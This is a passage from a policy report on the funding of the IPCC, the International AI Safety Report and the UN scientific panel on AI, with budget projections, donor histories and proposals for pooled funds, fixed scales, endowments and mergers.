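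Most of the increase in 2026 came from authors' meetings. Work on the seventh assessment was speeding up, and the physical science group alone planned two meetings that year instead of one. The forecast was slightly higher for 2027, at CHF 12.5 million, and lower for 2028, at CHF 9.8 million. The IPCC therefore needs the most money in the middle of a cycle, but its income depends on what governments feel able to give that year.

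The approved budget for 2026 was probably somewhat below CHF 12.1 million, because governments decided in Lima to limit the editing of the sixth assessment to the summaries and glossaries. The proposal had included an extra CHF 611,882 for technical editing in five languages.

The IPCC usually spends well below its budget. In 2025 it spent about two-thirds of what governments had approved. One reason is that it budgets for more travellers than attend. The budget for the Lima session included 120 subsidised journeys, but the fund supported only 78 participants, including some secretariat staff and translators, according to a secretariat report (IPCC, 2026).

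### How long the savings could last

Contributions to the IPCC's fund fell from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024 and CHF 3.8 million in 2025. The secretariat reported in a fundraising paper for the March 2026 session in Bangkok that the fund's balance had dropped from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million during 2025 (IPCC, 2026). The 2025 figures were preliminary.

According to PINA, a Pacific news service, Ermira Fida of the IPCC secretariat said at the Bonn climate meetings in June 2026 that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived. She called this a serious concern for the current assessment. The IPCC had received even less by the end of June 2025, 11 per cent of that year's budget, and another CHF 2.6 million arrived over the next six months. If the approved 2026 budget was close to the proposal, 19 per cent is about CHF 2.3 million. If another CHF 2.6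 million arrives in the second half of 2026, the year's total will be about CHF 4.9 million, which is more than in 2025 but far less than the IPCC expected to spend.

If every year had the same CHF 3.1 million gap as 2025, the CHF 14.7 million in savings would last about 4.7 years, until the autumn of 2030. This estimate is too optimistic, because 2025 was a fairly cheap year.

The IPCC's savings would run out much sooner if it spent its full proposed 2026 budget of CHF 12.1 million every year. If it still received CHF 3.8 million a year, the annual gap would be CHF 8.3 million and the savings would last 1.8 years, until the autumn of 2027. This estimate is too pessimistic because the IPCC rarely spends its full budget.

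The secretariat's own projections fall between the two. They start from the budgets and subtract the savings that the IPCC usually makes, which gives spending of CHF 8.8 million in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027, 7.6 million in 2028 and 6.7 million in 2029. The secretariat also modelled two packages of cuts. The table shows the balance at the end of each year if contributions stay at CHF 3.8 million, in millions of Swiss francs, worked out from its spending figures:

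| End of year | Normal spending | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 2027 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| 2028 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2029 | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |

With normal spending, the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the assessment is complete. By the second half of 2027, the balance would already be below the CHF 5 million that the secretariat wants to keep in reserve to pay for an orderly closure if one is ever needed.

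### What the IPCC could cut

The secretariat has already made small savings by reducing staff travel, finding outside money for its pavilions at climate summits, scheduling meetings back to back and leaving a junior post vacant.

The "significant" package would move most meetings online from 2027 but keep plenary sessions and the authors' final meetings in person. It would also limit editing and translation to the summaries and glossaries of the main reports. Even with these changes, the fund would be below its reserve by the end of 2028.

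The "severe" package would put every meeting online, as during the pandemic, and end editing, translation and printing for the whole seventh assessment. It would cut 2027 spending from CHF 9.8 million to CHF 3.1 million, and the fund would start growing again. But the cuts would fall mostly on people the budget is meant to help, since delegates from developing countries would lose their travel money and governments that work in Spanish or Arabic would have to translate the summaries themselves.

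### A small group of donors

All 195 member governments can use the IPCC's reports, but only 26 contributed to the Trust Fund in 2024. The United States, France and Norway provided almost half the money that year. Since 1989 the United States has given CHF 53.4 million, about 30 per cent of the total. The EU and the UNFCCC have each given about CHF 12.5 million, Germany CHF 12.1 million and France CHF 11.3 million.

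These totals leave out some large payments for specific purposes. Japan has given CHF 6.1 million in ordinary contributions, but the IPCC's accounts also show about CHF 41 million from Japan for the emissions unit, bringing its total to about CHF 47 million. The United States has given CHF 56 million, including earlier payments for translation and publications. If all these payments are counted, the American share is closer to 25 per cent.

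Contributions can also fall sharply when a large donor stays but gives much less in a given year. The EU's recorded contribution fell from CHF 3.1 million in 2023 to CHF 39,532 in 2024, which accounts for most of that year's decline. The EU may not have intended a cut, since it tends to give large grants at irregular intervals, but the effect on the fund is much the same if no other grant arrives in the meantime.

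### American contributions under successive presidents

The IPCC's donor table, in its paper for Lima, gives American contributions as a single sum up to 2009 and year by year after that:

| Period | Presidents | Average per year (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–2009 | George H. W. Bush to Obama's first year | 1.56 million |
| 2010–2016 | Obama | 1.96 million |
| 2017–2020 | Trump, first term | 0.37 million |
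| 2021–2024 | Biden | 1.38 million |
| January–June 2025 | Trump, second term | None |

The United States gave nothing in 2017, then slightly under CHF 400,000 in each of the next two years, while Trump was still president. Biden raised the contribution, but not to Obama's level. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the average under Biden at US$1.7 million, a little more than the IPCC's table implies. It says the contribution fell to zero under Trump.

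Other donors quickly filled the first gap. Excluding the United States, contributions rose from CHF 2.4 million in 2016 to CHF 4.6 million in 2017, so the fund's income rose that year even though it had lost its biggest donor. Norway increased its contribution from CHF 57,887 to CHF 454,782. Sweden, Switzerland and the UK also gave several hundred thousand francs more, though part of the British money was for later years. The French pledge followed in 2018, along with CHF 1.5 million from Denmark, also spread over several years.

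In 2025, by contrast, other donors did not replace the CHF 1.4 million that the United States had given the year before. Their combined support stayed roughly steady, since they had given CHF 3.8 million in 2024 and total contributions in 2025 were again CHF 3.8 million. In April 2026 the Lowy Institute noted that a handful of willing governments could cover the shortfall, but that none had come forward. This may be partly because many of the European governments that helped in 2017 have since had to find more money for defence.

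The United States has also stopped taking part as a government. Its delegation missed the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, according to The Japan Times (2025). Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) attributed the pressure on the budget to "the US withdrawal", and *The IPCC's turbulent life after Trump* (Lohman, 2026) shared a newsletter reporting that Trump had pulled the country out of the IPCC. The IPCC charges no membership dues, so the United States has no unpaid dues, and a later president could probably resume contributions without paying for the missed years.

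Individual Americans still work for the IPCC. One of them, Ko Barrett, was its interim Secretary in October 2026, according to Bomzan. About 18 per cent of IPCC authors have come from the United States, more than twice the British share. Benjamin Horton, who directs the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told The Japan Times that the IPCC "fails" without the United States, but he was referring largely to American research, data and climate models. If the US government cut those too, IPCC authors would have less to assess, and a bigger Trust Fund would not solve that problem.

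### The session that ended without a budget

Governments were due to approve the 2027 budget in Addis Ababa in October 2026. By then the budget depended on the outcome of a long dispute over when to publish the seventh assessment. IISD reported after the Bangkok session that the next budget needed to reflect the expected workload, which the secretariat could not know for each year without a timetable.

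Many European, African and Pacific countries want all three volumes in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia want at least some of them in 2029, and argue that developing countries need more time to review the science. The Addis Ababa session ended on 16 October with neither a timetable nor a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described the result as a "serious funding crisis". Without a decision by the end of December, the secretariat would have entered 2027 with no approved budget, however much money it had. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the reports published an open letter in November about the timetable and the funding shortage.

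The session resumed online on 1 December, and governments agreed a budget early on 4 December. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, a report from the news agency AFP, puts it at about CHF 10 million. That is a fifth less than the forecast governments saw in Lima.

A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries opposing publication in 2028 first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, but dropped the idea when a coalition from five continents resisted it and China changed its position. France favours the earlier timetable, so its diplomats may have portrayed their opponents' tactics unfavourably. But the account is consistent with *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), which lists China among the countries that had resisted the 2028 deadline.

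Donors can weaken the IPCC by withholding money, but these countries contributed too little for that to have much effect. Saudi Arabia has given the Trust Fund CHF 16,500 since 1989, all of it before 2010. Russia has given CHF 300,000 and China CHF 285,320. India isn't in the donor table. China also hosts part of a technical support unit, and India says it has helped in kind. Their influence over the budget came from the consensus rule, which allows a member that pays nothing to stop the IPCC from spending what others have paid.

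It is not yet clear how much work the December agreement allows. The IPCC announced that work on all planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading" in Le Figaro, because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Gerrit Hansen wrote in a comment on Carbon Brief's website that she had heard the decision covers work only up to the next plenary, in Singapore in March 2027, and leaves out other important milestones. Robert McSweeney of Carbon Brief replied that he had heard the same. If they are right, governments may have to argue about part of the 2027 programme again in the spring.

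### Whether the IPCC can finish the seventh assessment

The secretariat and UNEP have both warned that the IPCC's current pattern of spending and contributions can't continue. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, told governments in Bangkok that spending was exceeding contributions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The secretariat concluded that it could not guarantee the assessment would be completed without new donors, larger contributions or spending cuts.

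Skea was calmer, telling Inside Climate News after the Bangkok session that he didn't have "existential angst" about funding at the moment. He said the IPCC should have enough money to finish the planned reports by 2029, though some of the worst scenarios carried risks.

The secretariat's figures are consistent with both views. The IPCC started 2026 with CHF 14.7 million. Four more years of contributions at the 2025 level would add CHF 15.2 million, for a total of CHF 29.9 million. Normal spending to the end of 2029 would be CHF 32.9 million, leaving a shortfall of CHF 3 million, or CHF 750,000 a year. Two or three governments could cover that between them, or the IPCC could save it by holding more meetings online. Skea's confidence therefore seems reasonable, as long as governments keep approving budgets and contributions don't fall further.

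The December budget changes this only slightly. The secretariat projected a balance of CHF 9.7 million at the end of 2026. If that projection holds and contributions stay at CHF 3.8 million, spending the full CHF 10 million in 2027 would leave the IPCC with CHF 3.5 million at the end of that year. Spending two-thirds of the budget, as it did in 2025, would leave it with about CHF 6.8 million.

Keeping the CHF 5 million reserve is harder. The secretariat calculates that, with normal spending, the IPCC would need contributions of at least CHF 5.8 million a year until 2029, CHF 2 million more than it received in 2025. The United States gave almost exactly CHF 2 million a year under Obama. Even with contributions of CHF 5.8 million a year, the IPCC would begin its eighth assessment with only the money it had set aside for closing down.

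## The three arrangements compared, and proposals for steadier funding

The IPCC is the only one of the three bodies known to have savings, though they are shrinking. The Report depends on one government, which has announced no money for another edition, and the UN Panel depends on borrowed staff and a few donors. Several researchers and advisers have suggested steadier funding arrangements, but hardly any have estimated what these would cost.

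### The arrangements side by side

| Body | Known cash per year | Main payer | Number of donors | In-kind support | Transparency of amounts | Reserves | Next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | £782,820 in two contracts for the 2026 edition; staff costs unknown | UK government | One known | Advisers' and reviewers' time; value unknown | Contract values only | None known | Overdue: the last known contract was due to end in March 2026 |
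| UN Panel | Unknown | Unknown | Four named | Staff on loan from UN bodies; donors' share unknown | Donors' names only | Unknown | Unknown for donations; yearly for the UN budget |
| IPCC | CHF 3.8 million received, CHF 6.9 million spent (2025) | United States in 2024; unknown for 2025 | 26 governments (2024) | Technical support units, two senior salaries, offices, meetings; value mostly unknown | Cash from each donor; little of the in-kind support | CHF 14.7 million (end of 2025) | Yearly; part of the 2027 budget may need a decision in March 2027 |

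The amounts in the cash column cover different things. The Report's £782,820 went mainly to writers and excludes the cost of the civil servants in the secretariat. The IPCC spends most of its cash on staff, meetings and travel, and does not pay its authors.

The amount of work differs too. The UK paid for one edition of the International AI Safety Report, which took about a year and covered only the risks of the most capable AI. A year of IPCC spending pays for part of an assessment that typically takes five to seven years, plus some work on special reports and emissions guidelines. The UN Panel has to cover the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks.

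Rough estimates of the missing items make the comparison somewhat fairer. Suppose the 21 people in the UN Panel's secretariat spend between a quarter and half of their time on it, at $150,000 a year each, and the Panel meets in person once a year for $108,000 to $168,000. The Panel would then cost about $0.9 million to $1.7 million a year, mostly in salaries that UN bodies already pay. With an allowance for civil servants' time, the Report's 2026 edition cost roughly £0.9 million to £1.4 million, so the two probably cost similar amounts. The IPCC costs much more, almost CHF 11 million in 2025 if its technical support units cost CHF 4 million.

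### If the largest payer leaves

Without UK support, work on the Report would stop, at least for a while. The UK government has promised to keep providing the secretariat, but the promise does not cover writers' fees, and the government has published nothing that would let other countries enforce it. There is no trust fund for other donors to pay into. Another government could reuse the text, which has an open licence, but it would have to find its own staff and writers.

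Nobody has tested this, because the UK has been the only known funder from the start. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental research body, did find a permanent home. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how the OECD hosted its secretariat and later integrated the two organisations' work. The move was presumably easier because the staff were already at the OECD. The Report's secretariat is split between a British government institute and a Canadian research institute, so no international organisation is in the same position to take it over.

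The UN Panel would continue if its largest donor left, because the General Assembly created it and its members work without pay. It would probably lose in-person meetings first. Its members could work online instead, but might then miss their deadlines. A bigger danger is the United States withholding its UN dues, since that could affect the staff whom UN departments lend to the Panel.

The IPCC has lost its American contribution twice. Other governments more than replaced it in 2017, but they did not in 2025, so the IPCC used its savings. With normal spending and contributions at the 2025 level, those savings would run out by the end of 2028. That gives governments time to find new donors or cut costs, which they would not have with the International AI Safety Report.

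### If a donor objects to a finding

British ministers can't rewrite the Report, because the Chair has the final say, but they could decline to reappoint him or to pay for another edition. There is no sign that they have threatened either over a finding. One objection on record came from Ireland, which is not known to have paid anything. Its representative on the advisory panel found the tone of the interim version "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. The rules allowed the representative to record a dissent, and the interim version still came out in time for the Seoul summit.

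Donors to the UN Panel have no formal power over its text either. They can stop giving. None is known to have done so because of a finding, but the Panel has published so little that this is only weak reassurance. The United States, the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, voted against appointing the Panel's members, but they were appointed anyway.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line before publication, and any government can object, whether or not it contributes money. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University policy brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) warn that this procedure is slow and that governments may soften what a summary emphasises. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Having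 more donors would not remove these problems.

Velasco and colleagues also suggest that voluntary donors may influence the IPCC's priorities or timelines, but give no example. American payments have risen and fallen with changes of president, so they seem to reflect each administration's general attitude to climate policy more than its response to particular findings.

Governments can also reject a report after it is finished. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agriculture, carried out by more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008, which favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected it. The two AI bodies are probably more exposed to such rejection than the IPCC, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and can't easily disown them afterwards.

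### If the workload doubles

The UK has no published commitment to pay more if the Report needs more work. Doubling the work Mila manages would cost about another £720,000, assuming fees and overheads rose in proportion. The government has increased spending before; its second contract with Mila was worth 3.6 times as much as the first. The Report can also narrow its scope, as the 2026 edition did partly to avoid repeating the UN Panel's work.

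The UN Panel may face a much heavier workload next year. Its July report was preliminary, and the United Nations has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. If that report took twice as many meeting hours as the preliminary one, a member who attended every meeting would spend about 228 hours in them, on the same assumptions as before. The extra time would be unpaid, and the resolution provides no extra staff. To limit the work, the Panel could drop its optional thematic briefs or cover fewer subjects in depth.

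If the General Assembly itself asked for more, the Secretariat would first have to estimate the cost. The Assembly might still not provide any money. The draft decision on the nuclear war panel told the Secretariat to try to absorb the cost of that panel's videoconferences, and the Assembly could do the same here.

At the IPCC, governments decide how much work to do before they know who will pay for it. The proposed budget for authors' and expert meetings rose by 69 per cent from 2025 to 2026, while contributions were falling. Volunteers take on part of any extra work, and the IPCC can postpone publication if they can't keep up. The AI bodies can't delay as easily, because a yearly summit or UN meeting sets their deadlines.

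### Pooled contributions without earmarks

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues proposed a pooled or ring-fenced fund. They addressed the proposal to member states and the UN Secretariat because the UN Panel can't decide how others pay for it. They did not estimate how much money the fund would need.

The sum need not be large. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended creating the Panel, suggested meeting in person perhaps twice a year. At $108,000 to $168,000 a meeting, plus the UN's standard 13 per cent for overheads, two meetings would cost between $244,000 and $380,000. Five donors could split that, giving about $49,000 to $76,000 each. These amounts exclude the secretariat's salaries and travel.

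However, pooling doesn't make governments give more. The IPCC already pools most of its contributions, yet they fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The biodiversity panel IPBES also has a trust fund, which Velasco and colleagues consider flexible but dependent on constant fundraising. They add that the fundraising could influence research priorities, which pooling is supposed to prevent.

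Supporters could reply that pooling is meant to protect independence and that the UN Panel needs far less money than the IPCC. This is a fair answer as long as UN bodies keep lending it staff. If the Panel had to hire its own secretariat, it would need several times as much money and would soon face the same fundraising problem as IPBES.

### A fixed scale of payments

Nobody appears to have published a separate scale of payments for the Report, the UN Panel or the IPCC. The obvious model is UNSCEAR, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955 and pays for from the regular budget. Velasco and colleagues say this arrangement has given UNSCEAR almost seven decades of stability but also limits the scale of its work.

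Suppose the UN Panel had a yearly budget of $2 million, a round number chosen to cover some paid staff as well as meetings. Under the UN's existing scale, the largest contributor would owe at most 22 per cent, or $440,000, and the smallest would owe $20. The cost would be trivial for almost every state.

The main obstacle is political opposition from the United States. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Panel doesn't control anything, but the United States voted against appointing its members, so it is unlikely to accept a permanent bill for it. It could also delay the proposal for a long time, because the budget committee customarily decides by consensus.

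A fixed scale would still raise $1.56 million if the largest contributor refused to pay and everyone else paid in full. But the UN is already short of cash, so the Panel might not receive all of its approved budget. UNSCEAR is also easier to agree on than the UN Panel. Pouget and colleagues point out that radiation science is relatively stable and that UNSCEAR avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology. The UN Panel has to assess a fast-changing industry, including its opportunities.

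States that owe money may also want more control. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a submission from the Oxford Martin School, proposed a council of 40 member states that could make recommendations on the Panel's budget. The council would also have approved the final report and could have changed its wording by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues saw this as a way to win political support without giving every government a veto, but it would have let governments overrule the scientists, which the Assembly's final resolution does not allow.

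A group of countries could share the cost of the Report outside the UN. Pouget and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, whose members fund it and send delegates to set its main directions, while scientists do the research. If the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition had split its highest estimated cost of £1.4 million equally, each would have paid about £48,000. Poorer countries could pay less and the others more.

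### An endowment or multi-year pledges

Pouget and colleagues wanted an annual report on advanced AI to have a permanent host, a lasting mandate and "a long-term commitment of resources". They did not say how much money it needed or for how many years. Governments could make such a commitment by pledging money for several editions or by creating an endowment, an invested fund whose returns pay the yearly costs.

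Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an endowment for any of the three bodies, possibly because the endowments would have to be so large. Assuming a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, the Report would need an endowment of £19.6 million to cover the two contracts for its 2026 edition, or £35 million to cover the highest estimate of the full cost. The IPCC would need CHF 173 million, more than three times what the United States has contributed to its Trust Fund since 1989, to keep spending as much each year as it did in 2025.

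An endowment would also commit donors to an institution whose design they might later regret. AI has changed enough since 2023 that the Report has already narrowed its subject, and the participating countries haven't yet agreed on a host. The endowment's rules could allow for such changes, but someone would have to decide when to make them, and donors would probably disagree about who.

Pledges cost less and are easier to end. A commitment of £1.57 million would pay for two more editions if the contracts cost the same as in 2025/2026 and the government continued to provide the secretariat. The next two summits would be natural occasions to make such a pledge. Switzerland is to host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, from the Oxford Martin School AI Governance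 Initiative, argues that the summits should have a more formal structure and examines how to arrange the hosting and the secretariat. If governments settled those questions, they could settle the Report's funding at the same time.

The main weakness of a pledge is that a new government can abandon it. Parliaments often approve spending one year at a time, so even a sincere promise may depend on later budgets. France paid its 2018 pledge to the IPCC over four years, which shows that the method can work, but the IPCC was short of money again a few years after the last payment.

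### Money from industry behind a barrier

AI companies could easily afford to pay for both AI bodies. The General Assembly has invited them to support the UN Panel, provided the contributions are public. In 2025, the International Chamber of Commerce commented on much of the first full draft of the resolution, but not on the donor clause.

A barrier would need to stop companies from choosing the subjects or threatening to withdraw over a finding. Companies could, for example, commit equal amounts for five years to a fund run by officials who have no part in the writing. Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for such a barrier for either AI body. Morse and colleagues suggested restricting participation instead of funding. Their proposal would have barred anyone with current industry ties from the main expert committee, allowed at most three such experts in each working group,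 and given companies their own advisory council.

The hardest problem with company funding is how it would look. Ahmed drew attention to the UN Panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and direct payments from the companies would attract far more criticism. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls wide agreement during the negotiations that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Governments disagreed much more about how independent the Panel should be of governments.

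A compulsory levy on AI companies would answer part of this objection, because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a report. But the UN has no power to impose one. A government could tax AI companies and give the Panel some of the revenue, but the Panel would then depend on that government.

Companies may not offer the Panel much money anyway. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that the private sector gave only $83,155 between 2017 and 2024 to the Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals. The fund received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. AI companies have more reason to care about the Panel than about a general development fund, but their interest in the Panel also makes their money controversial.

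The advisory body's best-known cost figure, $350 million to $1 billion a year, would pay for computing power, training data and skills in countries that lack them, not for the Panel's work. Companies would contribute partly in kind. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises plans for a global AI fund, but that dispute is not about the cost of the Panel's own work.

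AI companies may help more by contributing data than money. Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would collect test results and usage figures from the companies, remove confidential details and pass the rest to scientists. The experts would then not need to accept any money from the companies. Reporting rules might still be necessary, because the companies could choose what to disclose.

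### Joining the Report with the UN Panel, or dividing the work

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed pairing a yearly report on advanced AI with a UN report that would cover AI broadly, appear every few years and closely involve governments. They thought one body would struggle to be fast, technically deep and politically representative at once.

The General Assembly set up the UN Panel with independent experts, a yearly report and no government approval of the text. This makes the Panel more like the Report than Pouget and colleagues intended, which weakens their case for paying for both. Their case still partly holds because the two cover different subjects, especially since the Report narrowed its scope. They also accepted that if only one process were possible, the UN should probably lead it.

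Morse and colleagues proposed that each of the Panel's four working groups have a vice-chair from an organisation with its own staff and expertise, with AISI filling that role in the group on capabilities and risks. They thought this would make it easier to integrate the Panel's report with the International AI Safety Report if governments wished. It would also have provided staff without a new UN budget, but at some cost to the organisations. The proposal called for 75 to 100 experts in total and at least nine publications a year, far more than the Panel has now.

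A merger would probably save little. If the UK gave its £720,000 for writers and production to the UN, the standard overhead would take about £83,000. Suppose the nine AISI staff each cost £70,000 a year and now spend half their time on the Report. If a joint secretariat halved that time, it would save £157,500, or about £75,000 after the overhead. The UN might also have to hire the writers as consultants, because the Panel's own members can't take a fee.

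The strongest argument against merging is that one funding crisis or political dispute could then stop both reports. Merging might also slow the work, as Pouget and colleagues warned. Supporters of a merger could answer that the Panel's first report took less than four months and that governments would have only one body to support. But the Panel had help from staff lent by other UN bodies, which could recall them, and it has yet to produce a comprehensive report.

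Dividing the work also has drawbacks. Both bodies ask some of the same experts for their time, and they may end up asking the same governments for money. The ICC wanted the Panel to draw on work by the OECD and the AI safety institutes to avoid duplication. The UN's advisory body recommended building on the UK-commissioned report. The Panel could avoid duplication by citing the Report on frontier risks and using its own members' time for subjects the Report no longer covers, such as bias and privacy.

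Separate reports would still leave the UK looking for a successor. Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible hosts:

- **The network of AI safety institutes** could collect money from its members and share the work, but some institutes might have to take staff away from their main tasks.
- **The OECD** has long experience of producing yearly technical reports. China is not a member, however, and decisions generally need the agreement of all 38 countries that are.
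- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, would be more independent of governments, but it often raises money project by project and would probably need new donors.

The OECD looks the most practical of these if continuity is the priority, since it already has permanent staff and took in the Global Partnership on AI. Choosing it would not by itself bring in money for writers, and the 2024 paper gives no estimate of what any host would need.

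Pouget and colleagues also suggested a formal agreement under which the UN would request the independent report each year and use it in its work. The agreement would cost very little and could give governments other than the UK a reason to contribute. The UK could sign it before a new host takes over, but the UN would want some assurance that there would be another edition.
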